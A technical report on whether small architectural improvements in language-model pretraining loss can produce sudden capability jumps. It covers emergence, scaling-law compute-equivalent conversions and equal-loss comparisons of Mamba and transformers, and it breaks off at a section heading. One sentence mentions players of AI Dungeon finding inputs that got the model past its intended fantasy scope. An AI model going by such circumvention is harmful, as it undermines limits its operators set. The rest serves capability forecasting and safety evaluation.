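# Can a small improvement in pretraining loss cause a sudden jump in AI capability?

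## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which developers run a huge amount of text through the network and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives higher probability to whatever comes next. The model predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, a token averages about 0.7 of a word.

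Pretraining loss is the standard measure of how well a model predicts. Take a text of $N$ tokens that the model did not train on, note the probability $p$ that the model gave to each token that really came next, and average the negative logarithms:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Pretraining loss is measured in nats per token, and lower is better. At a loss of 2.00, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is $e^{-2}$, or about 13.5%.

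Loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters, text and compute, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares the three inputs to ingredients in a chemical reaction, because loss improves steadily if all of them grow together, but a shortage of any one limits the gain. A common way to write the law is $L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is training compute and researchers fit the other numbers to past training runs. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The rest is the reducible loss, which scale or a better design can remove.

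A network's architecture is the design of its layers, how they connect, and how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones. Nearly all large language models so far use some version of the transformer architecture. A better architecture reaches a lower loss with the same compute.

Most people outside a laboratory care more about how well a model performs downstream tasks, such as adding numbers, answering exam questions or writing programs, than about its loss. Ganguli and colleagues report that lower loss goes with better scores on average across many such tasks, but individual tasks can behave quite differently from the average.

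This report uses an invented example throughout. A developer has a model with a loss of 2.00 nats per token. Its engineers train a model with a new architecture, using the same compute, and the loss falls to 1.97. The typical probability assigned to the right token rises from 13.5% to 13.9%. The old model scored at chance on a task that matters, such as a step in finding software vulnerabilities. Should the developer expect the new model to do about as badly, or might it suddenly be able to do the task?

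### Four premises

The case for expecting a sudden change runs as follows.

1. A new architecture lowers pretraining loss, and lowers it smoothly. This fails if the gain is an accident of one training run, if the engineers compared the new design with a badly tuned old one, or if the advantage shrinks to nothing at the size they intend to build.
2. What a model can do depends on its loss, whichever architecture produced that loss. Pairs of models with equal loss and clearly unequal abilities would defeat this.
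3. Some abilities have sharp loss thresholds. Above a certain loss the model scores at chance, and below it the score climbs. This fails if the flat stretch comes from the way testers score the answers, or if the climb turns out to be gradual once somebody trains enough models to fill in the curve.
4. A small gain can carry a model across a threshold. This fails if the climb takes up a stretch of loss much wider than the gain, so that the model moves only a little way up the slope. It also fails, for a given ability, if the model starts too far away.

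The conclusion is that a small improvement in loss can cause a jump in capability. A jump is a rise in a capability, from one model to the next, that is far larger than expected from the earlier trend.

The fourth premise is hard to deny as a possibility, since a model just short of a sharp threshold needs only a small improvement to cross it. It is harder to say how often that happens. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred abilities had thresholds spread evenly between losses of 2.5 and 1.5. A move from 2.00 to 1.97 would cross three of them on average, but the chance of crossing the threshold for any one ability named in advance would be 3%. The same small gain can therefore make it likely that some ability will jump, while a jump in any particular ability remains improbable.

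If the second premise is true and ability depends only on loss, the old architecture would also have crossed the same thresholds, but later and with more compute. A new architecture can add abilities that scaling the old one would not have produced only if the premise is false. In that case, loss is a poor guide to what the new model can do, and the model may be more or less capable than its loss suggests.

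### Where the idea of sharp thresholds came from

The third premise owes a great deal to GPT-3's arithmetic. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested eight models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all of which had trained on 300 billion tokens. They wrote ten sets of 2,000 random sums and counted an answer only if it was exactly right. In the "few-shot" setting, the prompt held fifty solved problems before the question, and the model got no further training. The percentages of correct answers for addition were:

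| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 3.5 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 4.5 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ | 8.9 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 11.9 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 55.5 | 8.4 | 0.40 |
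| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100.0 | 80.4 | 25.5 |

Six models in a row score under 1% on three-digit addition, and then the largest scores about 80%. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the jump. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. The wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests the model was calculating, with errors.

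But Brown and colleagues had no model between the last two rows of the table, where compute rises more than thirteenfold, so the three-digit scores fit a sudden jump and a gradual rise equally well. The improvement in two-digit addition looks more gradual, with scores passing through 9%, 12% and 55% on the way up. Where the rise appears to start also depends partly on the test, including the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 15.4% on three-digit addition after one solved example and only 8.4% after fifty.

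Ganguli and colleagues set this beside two other cases. Gopher, a DeepMind model, scored below 30% at every size under 6 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing yields 25%. At 280 billion parameters it scored 60%. With Google's program-writing models, the share of generated programs that solved their assigned problem rose from 6% to 13% when model size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after improving very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size. Loss improved smoothly throughout. Ganguli and colleagues explain how sudden gains on particular tasks can accompany smooth improvement in loss by comparing them to weather, which varies far more from day to day than seasonal averages do. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts. If one token in 100,000 were the answer to a sum, and a model cut its loss on those tokens by 3 nats, its overall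 loss would fall by 0.00003, a thousandth of the gain in the invented example.

The pattern got its name from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a chart, the score stays near random up to some critical scale and then rises well above it. Their examples include:

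- MMLU, where GPT-3, Gopher and a third model, Chinchilla, did no better than guessing at around 10²² FLOP and far better at 3 to 5 × 10²³.
- Multiple-choice questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where Gopher rose above chance only at its largest size.
- Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt leads the model to write out intermediate steps. It beat ordinary prompting only from about 10²³ FLOP.

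Wei and colleagues describe two cases that bear on architecture. The first is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it with one worked example. Brown and colleagues suspected the architecture or the training objective and proposed a network that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change, so scale was enough. The second case is a 62-billion-parameter PaLM that scored above chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and LaMDA, another Google model, had not, although both had more parameters and more training compute. Wei and colleagues suggest better data and differences in architecture as reasons. Nobody separated the two effects, because retraining the models with one difference at a time would have been too expensive. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence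 that architecture alone changed the scale at which models could do these tasks.

These thresholds are all measured in scale, but the argument depends on thresholds in loss. Wei and colleagues replotted the MMLU results for Gopher and Chinchilla against perplexity, the exponential of loss. The chart looked much the same because loss tracked compute closely in those models. The researchers warned that this relationship might not hold with newer techniques. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) later defined emergence in terms of loss.

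### Three meanings of "sudden"

People who argue about sudden abilities often mean different things by "sudden". A rise can be sharp, meaning the score stays flat as loss falls or compute grows, then climbs steeply. It can be unpredicted, meaning nobody who studied the earlier models expected it. Or it can be fast in calendar time, with only months between a model that cannot do the task and one that can.

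A sharp rise in capability can be predictable. Water boils abruptly, but at a known temperature. Similarly, a developer who knew the loss threshold for a task, and could forecast the next model's loss from a scaling law, could predict whether that model would cross the threshold. A sharp rise can also be slow. Charts of ability usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, where a short distance can represent a tenfold increase that might take a developer years to achieve.

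An ability could also grow gradually over several generations of models and still surprise the first person to test for it. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a language model accepts any input, so a skill can go unnoticed until somebody tries the right prompt. Their example is AI Dungeon, a role-playing game that used a version of GPT-3 with extra training on fantasy stories. Players found inputs that made it discuss any topic, which gave them access to the model's full range of abilities.

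Finally, the speed of a capability gain depends on how far apart developers space their models. Someone who had used only the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 and then got the largest one would have seen accuracy on three-digit addition rise from 8% to 80% in one step, whatever the shape of the curve between them. Similarly, a developer who switches to a new architecture gets the whole gain in one training run, so the drop in loss from 2.00 to 1.97 happens quickly even if every ability improves smoothly over that range.

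Wei and colleagues' definition combines the first two meanings, because it treats a flat-then-steep curve as one that nobody could have extrapolated. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, note that this definition added unpredictability and the size of the rise to older ideas of emergence from physics. They also hold that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the older sense, which requires a new and simpler description of what goes on inside the system. That is a fair point about the word, but for someone deciding what to test before a release, how the model behaves matters more than whether the behaviour is called emergent.

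### The main positions

Ganguli and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both hold that specific abilities, including harmful ones, are hard to predict even when loss is predictable. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the apparent jumps come from "the researcher's choice of metric" and that continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change (abstract quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), accepts this explanation for some reported cases and rejects it for others.

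Another approach is to ask how often any technology improves suddenly. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the previous rate a single advance delivers at once. Chess programs made a jump of a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than ten years seem rare on measures that people care about, and AI Impacts had verified about five of them.

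Two of the arguments for expecting more from AI are close to the one at issue here. The first is that if intelligence rests on a simple idea, finding it could bring an enormous gain in one step. The second is that steady technical progress can still cross a threshold where the payoff jumps, as a slightly better boat may be the first to reach the next island. AI Impacts finds both weak. People have invented many simple things, but few of these inventions brought sudden leaps. And when a large payoff lies just past a threshold, developers should spend more and more to reach it, until the spending offsets much of the gain. AI Impacts calls its own conclusion an open question.

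The reply about spending works only if developers know where the threshold is. Nobody set out to build a model that could add three-digit numbers, and Wei and colleagues stress that pretraining does not explicitly include the tasks on their list. The low base rate also excludes measures that rise above zero for the first time, which AI Impacts treats separately, and a task stuck at chance is very nearly such a measure. AI Impacts answers that if the new ability were important, some broader measure that people already tracked ought to jump as well. So the historical record gives reason to doubt that a gain of 0.03 nats will transform AI as a whole, but it is poor evidence about whether a particular task will go from 1% to 80%.

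## Converting a lower loss into equivalent training compute

The drop from 2.00 to 1.97 nats is only 1.5% of the loss, but that percentage understates the improvement, because most of the loss is irreducible and the rest falls very slowly as compute grows. A more useful measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to reach the new architecture's loss with the old architecture. A gain of 2 means the old architecture would need twice as much compute to match the new one.

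### The conversion formula

The calculation starts from the scaling law that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to more than 400 training runs at DeepMind:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the irreducible loss, the second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. Training takes about $C = 6ND$ operations, so with a fixed compute budget a developer can make the model larger only by training it on less text.

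To find the best split, substitute $D = C/6N$ into the law and set the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) does step by step. The result is

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At the best split, then, the two extra losses keep a fixed ratio to each other however large the budget. For that to hold, $N$ must grow as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$ and $D$ as $C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$, and both terms then shrink at the same rate:

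$$L(C) - E = K\,C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

This is the one-variable law from the previous section, with $\gamma$ as its exponent and $K$ as a constant.

Now suppose that a new architecture removes a fraction $r$ of the reducible loss at the same compute. The old architecture, given $k$ times the compute, would multiply its reducible loss by $k^{-\gamma}$. The two match when $k^{-\gamma} = 1 - r$, so the compute-equivalent gain is

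$$k = (1-r)^{-1/\gamma}$$

With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, $\gamma$ is about 0.154, so doubling compute removes only about 10% of the reducible loss. An architecture that cuts the reducible loss by 10% is therefore worth about a doubling of compute. The formula uses only the old architecture's scaling law, so it works even if the new architecture scales differently.

### The invented example with different constants

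Hoffmann and colleagues found $E = 1.69$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. With these values, the reducible loss in the invented example falls 9.7%, from 0.31 to 0.28, which is equivalent to using about 1.9 times as much training compute.

Those constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the runs from the positions and colours of the points in a published chart, left out five outliers with very little training text, and fitted the law again. They got $E = 1.82$, $\alpha = 0.348$ and $\beta = 0.366$, which makes $\gamma$ about 0.178. One of the original researchers confirmed that the results differed because the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. The new constants imply that a developer should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches how DeepMind trained Chinchilla, the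 model it built to test the law, whereas the original constants imply about 70.

With the re-fit, the reducible loss falls by 16.4%, from 0.183 to 0.153, which is equivalent to using about 2.7 times as much training compute. Other reasonable fits have a higher irreducible loss, which makes the gain larger still. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the law to runs on C4, a large collection of web pages, and found an irreducible loss of about 1.87. Besiroglu and colleagues got 1.89 when they put the five outliers back.

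| Fit | $E$ | $\gamma$ | Reducible loss at 2.00 | Share removed at 1.97 | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.154 | 0.31 | 9.7% | 1.9 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, without outliers | 1.82 | 0.178 | 0.18 | 16.4% | 2.7 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 0.176 | 0.13 | 22.9% | 4.4 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with outliers | 1.89 | 0.196 | 0.11 | 27.3% | 5.1 |

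The same 0.03 nats is worth anything from 1.9 to 5.1 times the compute. Nearly all of the spread comes from $E$. If only $E$ changes between the first two rows, from 1.69 to 1.82, the gain rises from 1.9 to 3.2, and the steeper exponent then brings it back down to 2.7. The reason is easiest to see in an approximation that holds for small drops in loss $\Delta L$:

$$\ln k \approx \frac{\Delta L}{\gamma\,(L - E)}$$

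The gain depends on $E$ through the difference $L - E$, which is small when a model is already good, so a modest error in $E$ causes a large relative error in the difference. Besiroglu and colleagues give their value of $E$ a standard error of 0.03. Changing $E$ by that much in either direction, with the exponent held fixed, changes the gain from 2.7 to 2.3 or 3.4.

The approximation also shows that the same drop in nats equates to different amounts of compute depending on the starting loss. With the re-fitted constants, lowering the loss from 3.00 to 2.97 is equivalent to only 15% more compute.

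I would not carry any of these constants over to another developer's model.

The irreducible loss $E$ depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into tokens, and published estimates for web text range from 1.68 to 2.01. At 2.01, the model in the example would already have a loss below the supposed minimum. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the scaling law's errors grow with the gap in compute between the runs used to fit it and the run being predicted. A developer can avoid assuming a value for $E$ by training the old architecture with two, three and five times the compute and seeing which run reaches a loss of 1.97. This is expensive at full size, but it measures the gain directly.

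Without such runs, 2.7-fold is a sensible central estimate of the equivalent compute gain in the example, with a plausible range of 2-fold to 5-fold. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a 2.7-fold gain equals roughly eight months of that growth.

### Gains that grow with scale

The transformer brought the largest architectural gain on record for language models. Before it, most language models were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary. The standard kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory network). A transformer can use every earlier token directly.

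Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the transformer's gain by fitting one scaling law to published results for 103 transformers and 127 other models, with an extra factor for the transformers. The transformer lowered reducible loss by 4.6%, which they converted into a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7).

Those two numbers look inconsistent with the formula, since a 4.6% cut with Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent corresponds to only 1.4 times the compute. The difference again comes from the irreducible loss, which Ho and colleagues set to zero because they could not estimate it reliably from their data. The whole loss then counts as reducible, and it falls much more slowly in percentage terms as compute grows, with an exponent of only about 0.02. A percentage cut in reducible loss therefore can't be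 interpreted without the value of $E$ used to calculate it. Ho and colleagues also did not control for how much preceding text the models could use, and longer texts may favour the transformer.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained their own models instead. In one set of experiments, they changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. The components included the activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer), the representation of word order, the normalisation that keeps signals at a steady size, and the optimiser that adjusts the parameters. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing an LSTM with a transformer, predicts a total gain of 21.7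 times, but the measured total was 7.9 times. A developer who combines several published improvements should therefore expect a total gain smaller than the product of the individual gains.

A second set of experiments used transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. With irreducible loss assumed to be 1.9, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times the transformer's compute to reach 2.5.

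The gap widens because the two architectures have different exponents. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If a new architecture has exponent $\gamma_{\text{new}}$ and an old one $\gamma_{\text{old}}$, the gain depends on the new architecture's compute:

$$k(C) \propto C^{\,\gamma_{\text{new}}/\gamma_{\text{old}} - 1}$$

With the measured values, every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. When the exponents are equal, the power of $C$ is zero, so the advantage is the same at every scale.

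A gain that grows with scale is the most likely to surprise a developer, because developers test new designs on small models, where such a gain is smallest. Suppose that a new design matches the old architecture trained with 1.2 times the compute in a test at $10^{20}$ FLOP, and that the developer plans a run at $10^{23}$ FLOP, where the old architecture would reach a loss of 2.00. If the gain stays at 1.2, the re-fitted constants give the new model a loss of 1.99. If the gain grows as fast as the transformer's did, it reaches about 17, and the loss falls to 1.93. A developer expecting a constant gain would have forecast a drop of 0.01 nats and got one of 0.07. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a design could even do worse than the old one in small tests and better at full size.

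Such cases seem to be rare. Gundlach and colleagues also compared a modern transformer with one that lacked four improvements made since 2017, and found almost the same exponents, 0.093 and 0.089. They cite two earlier studies that found little change in exponents across architectures. A new design that alters one part of the transformer will probably give a roughly constant gain, but one that replaces the way information moves between tokens is worth testing at several widely spaced sizes.

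The 7.9 and 29 are measurements, but the figures for larger models are extrapolations and very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the innovations they reviewed were together worth 3,360 times the compute, relative to an LSTM at 2023 compute budgets. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% gives totals from 485 to 35,860. They also acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap.

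### Gains that come from tuning

A network's loss depends on its architecture and on its hyperparameters, which are the settings engineers choose before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Engineers can measure a gain that does not exist if they tune the new architecture carefully but run the old one with inherited settings, and they can miss a real gain if they carefully tune only the old one.

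*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tuning a fair comparison takes. The researchers trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen hyperparameters, fitted a scaling law to the best results, and checked its predictions on models of up to 268 million parameters. They saw no scaling law with 4 hyperparameter configurations at each model size, and still could not estimate one reliably with 16. With 64, the law was clear but its predictions for larger models were poor. The predictions were accurate only with 256. How the researchers counted parameters made little difference compared with the number of configurations.

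Small models are the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, against 28.1% at 134 million. With four random tries at the smallest size, the chance of at least one coming that close would be only about 28%. Even that margin is wide, because if a token averages four characters, 0.1 bits per character is about 0.28 nats per token, or nine times the gain in the invented example.

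By this standard, Gundlach and colleagues tuned lightly, trying eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes and keeping most other settings fixed. The direction of their result is probably right, since the transformer did replace the LSTM, but the exponents deserve less trust than their narrow error bars suggest.

Lourie and colleagues also tested how far small models can settle whether to put a transformer's normalisation before or after each block of computation, a choice the field had taken nearly three years to settle in favour of "before". Within the sizes they trained, "before" scaled better and was easier to tune. Beyond those sizes, the result depended on how they fitted the irreducible loss, $E$. When they fitted a separate value for each design, "after" appeared to overtake "before" eventually. When both designs shared one value, "before" stayed ahead. Estimates of $E$ varied widely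 even between repeated samples of the same experiment, so a forecast that one architecture will overtake another at large scale may reflect only noise in those estimates.

In the invented example, the 0.03-nat gain is fairly reliable if it was measured at full size with both architectures well tuned, and larger models are less sensitive to imperfect settings. A forecast from a few small runs could easily be off by more than that.

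### Two measured gains of about this size

Chinchilla and its predecessor Gopher are very close to the invented example. DeepMind trained both with about the same compute, but Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' law, the losses are 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. These losses are calculated, and the improvement came mainly from a better balance between model size and training data, along with a few smaller changes such as a different optimiser. Still, comparing the two models gives an idea of how a 0.03-nat improvement can affect capability.

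Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60%, but the change varied widely by subject. Scores rose from 49.4% to 67.2% in conceptual physics, stayed at 41.1% in machine learning, and fell from 37% to 32% in college mathematics. Some of these tests are short, so part of this variation is noise.

A more recent case changes the architecture itself. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a single running signal that passes through the whole network, an arrangement called a residual connection. Hyper-connections replace that signal with several parallel ones, and the network learns how to mix them at each layer. The mixing adds little computation, but over many layers it can amplify the signals uncontrollably. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) measured amplification of up to 3,000 times in a model of 27 billion parameters, along with a sudden rise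 in loss about 12,000 steps into training. Their version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), requires the mixing weights to be non-negative and every row and column of the weight matrix to add up to 1. Each mixed signal is then a weighted average of the old ones, and the amplification stayed below about 1.6 times.

Xie and colleagues trained three models of 27 billion parameters, one with ordinary residual connections, one with hyper-connections and one with mHC. The final loss with mHC was 0.021 lower than with ordinary connections. Training took 6.7% longer. The scores, in percent, were:

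| Test | Ordinary | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
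| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

Xie and colleagues report a loss difference of 0.021 but don't convert it into a compute-equivalent gain. If the ordinary model had a loss of 2.00, that difference would be equivalent to 1.6 times the training compute with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, or 2.0 times with the re-fit. Allowing for the longer training time would reduce these figures to about 1.5 and 1.9.

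They also trained versions with 3 and 9 billion parameters and found that the advantage in loss shrank slightly as the models grew. That is compatible with a constant compute-equivalent gain, which removes the same fraction of the reducible loss at every scale. Since the reducible loss shrinks as models grow, so does the advantage in nats. Nothing in these runs suggests a gain that grows with scale. DeepSeek later used mHC in its V4 models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

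The scores rose by 1 to 7 points, with the largest gains on the three tests of multi-step reasoning. Seven points is a large gain for a 0.021-nat drop in loss, but it is hard to call it a jump without knowing how the ordinary architecture would have scored with 1.6 or 2 times the compute. The ordinary model could also already do part of every test, so the comparison provides no evidence about tasks on which the old model scores at chance. Because all three models had different architectures, the scores alone are not enough to separate the effect of lower loss from any direct effect of architecture on ability.

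## Whether models with the same loss have the same abilities

The mHC experiment doesn't show whether the lower loss or the design itself raised the scores. If ability depends only on loss and training data, a new architecture lets a model reach the same abilities with less compute, and a developer can forecast them by extrapolating from older models. But if the design also affects ability directly, two models with a loss of 1.97 can differ in what they can do, and a developer can't predict the difference from the loss.

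### Evidence that loss and data decide ability

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs on the Line* with more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For each checkpoint, they measured the loss on general text and the answer loss on nine multiple-choice tests. Answer loss is the average negative log-probability per token that a model gives to the correct answer. It can fall steadily while the model still picks the right option no more often than chance.

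The two losses followed a shifted power law:

$$L_{\text{answer}} \approx a\,(L_{\text{pre}} - E_{\text{pre}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{answer}}$$

$E_{\text{pre}}$ and $E_{\text{answer}}$ are the irreducible parts of the two losses, and the researchers fit $a$ and $\kappa$. One would expect a curve of this shape if both losses fall as power laws in compute, $C$. If $L_{\text{pre}} - E_{\text{pre}}$ is proportional to $C^{-\gamma}$ and $L_{\text{answer}} - E_{\text{answer}}$ to $C^{-\delta}$, then eliminating $C$ gives $\kappa = \delta/\gamma$. Because the resulting curve doesn't depend on compute, a more efficient architecture can move a model further along the curve without shifting it.

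Mayilvahanan and colleagues then looked for anything that did shift it. They compared models that differed in training text, tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) or architecture, matching the other two each time. The architectures were transformers, mainly Meta's Llama design, and Mamba, a state-space model that reads text in order and folds each token into a fixed-size memory, much as an LSTM does. To compare tokenizers fairly, they measured loss in bits per byte of text. Across a range of 2 bits per byte, the area between the fitted curves was 0.22 when the training text changed, 0.02 when the architecture changed and 0.01 when the tokenizer changed. That is an average gap of 0.11 bits per byte for the text and 0.01 for the architecture. Model size, context length (how much text the model reads at once) and optimiser settings also made almost no difference.

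They also paired Llama and Mamba models of about 420 million parameters, each after about 8 billion tokens of training. The two models in each pair below had the same loss on held-out text of the kind they had trained on. The other columns show answer loss on four tests, and the average also includes a fifth test.

| Training text | Model | Loss on that text | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA | ARC-Easy | Average |
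|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 3.94 | 5.27 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 3.96 | 5.73 | 4.04 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.14 | 6.07 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.18 | 5.96 | 4.68 |
| C4 (web pages) | Mamba | 3.17 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 3.73 | 6.34 | 4.75 |
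| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 3.76 | 6.25 | 4.78 |

Training text clearly affects answer loss more than architecture does. Answer loss on MMLU is only about half as large after training on FineWeb-Edu as after training on the Pile, whichever architecture is used. But the differences between architectures are small only by comparison. On FineWeb-Edu, Mamba's average answer loss is 0.16 lower than Llama's at equal pretraining loss. Between the 365-million and 417-million-parameter Llamas trained on the same text, pretraining loss fell by 0.08 and average answer loss by 0.32. At that rate, Mamba's advantage is equivalent to about 0.04 nats of pretraining loss, which is more than the entire gain in the invented example. The advantage may be noise, since on the other two kinds of text the gap is only 0.02 or 0.03 and changes direction. Still, we can't use a curve that is accurate only to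 within 0.04 nats to predict how a gain of 0.03 will affect a particular task.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models with at most about 420 million parameters, though they also included public models of up to 20 billion. They measured loss on the answers rather than accuracy, and their nine tests were mostly short questions about common sense, science and general knowledge. They argue that Llama, GPT and Mamba cover the main designs, so other architectures are unlikely to behave differently. That goes further than the evidence, because two of the three are transformers and none of the tests requires a model to find something in a long text.

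In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), average accuracy on five language tests followed a single curve against validation loss across several model sizes and several strategies for expanding the training set. The paper compared training settings, not rival architectures.

Lourie and colleagues call the pattern the perplexity–capability correspondence. In an appendix, they explain that the data determines a curve of abilities, the loss determines where a model falls on that curve, and the scaling law gives the compute needed to reach that point. They illustrate this with models of different sizes, training lengths and shapes, with the numbers of layers and attention heads chosen at random. Each task has its own curve, which may be noisy and need not always rise as loss falls.

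Their method for small-scale experiments lets a researcher choose between designs on loss alone, which assumes that models with the same loss have the same abilities. They checked this once, when they compared normalisation before and after each block, and found that accuracy followed the same trend against loss in both designs. But all their models were small variants of Llama, and they used six multiple-choice tests. Agreement between such similar models is weak evidence about a design that replaces the way information moves between tokens.

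### Copying and recall

The clearest exceptions come from tasks that require a model to look something up in its own input. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers, using models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from each family. All of them had been trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer. Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity than Pythia at a given size, so it should have done at least as well on these tasks if loss alone determined ability.

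One test gave the models an invented phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest of these Pythia models, at 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba, at 2.8 billion. Another test showed the models a passage twice, followed by its first word, and asked them to write the passage a third time. The smallest Pythia again did far better than the largest Mamba. When the researchers shuffled the words, which makes the text harder to compress, the largest Mamba copied no strings of length 300 correctly. On a more ordinary task, answering questions about a paragraph, the 2.8-billion-parameter models did about equally well when the paragraphs were short, but Mamba's score dropped faster as the paragraphs got longer.

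Limited memory explains part of this. A memory of $b$ bits can be in at most $2^b$ states, and there are $D^L$ different strings of $L$ tokens from a vocabulary of $D$, so a model that must copy a random string from memory can be right at most $2^b/D^L$ of the time. But even a memory of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the large Mamba models failed on strings that should have fitted. They hadn't learned to store the text in a way that let them repeat it.

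A transformer has an easier method, which is to search its input for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and output whatever came next. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can do this, and found signs that the transformers they trained on copying used this method. Those transformers also needed about a hundredth as many training examples as the best fixed-memory models.

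Mayilvahanan and colleagues' comparison included public models from the same two families, Pythia and Mamba. The two architectures therefore lie close to one curve on short multiple-choice questions, even though they perform very differently at looking up numbers in a phone book.

### How an average can hide a gap

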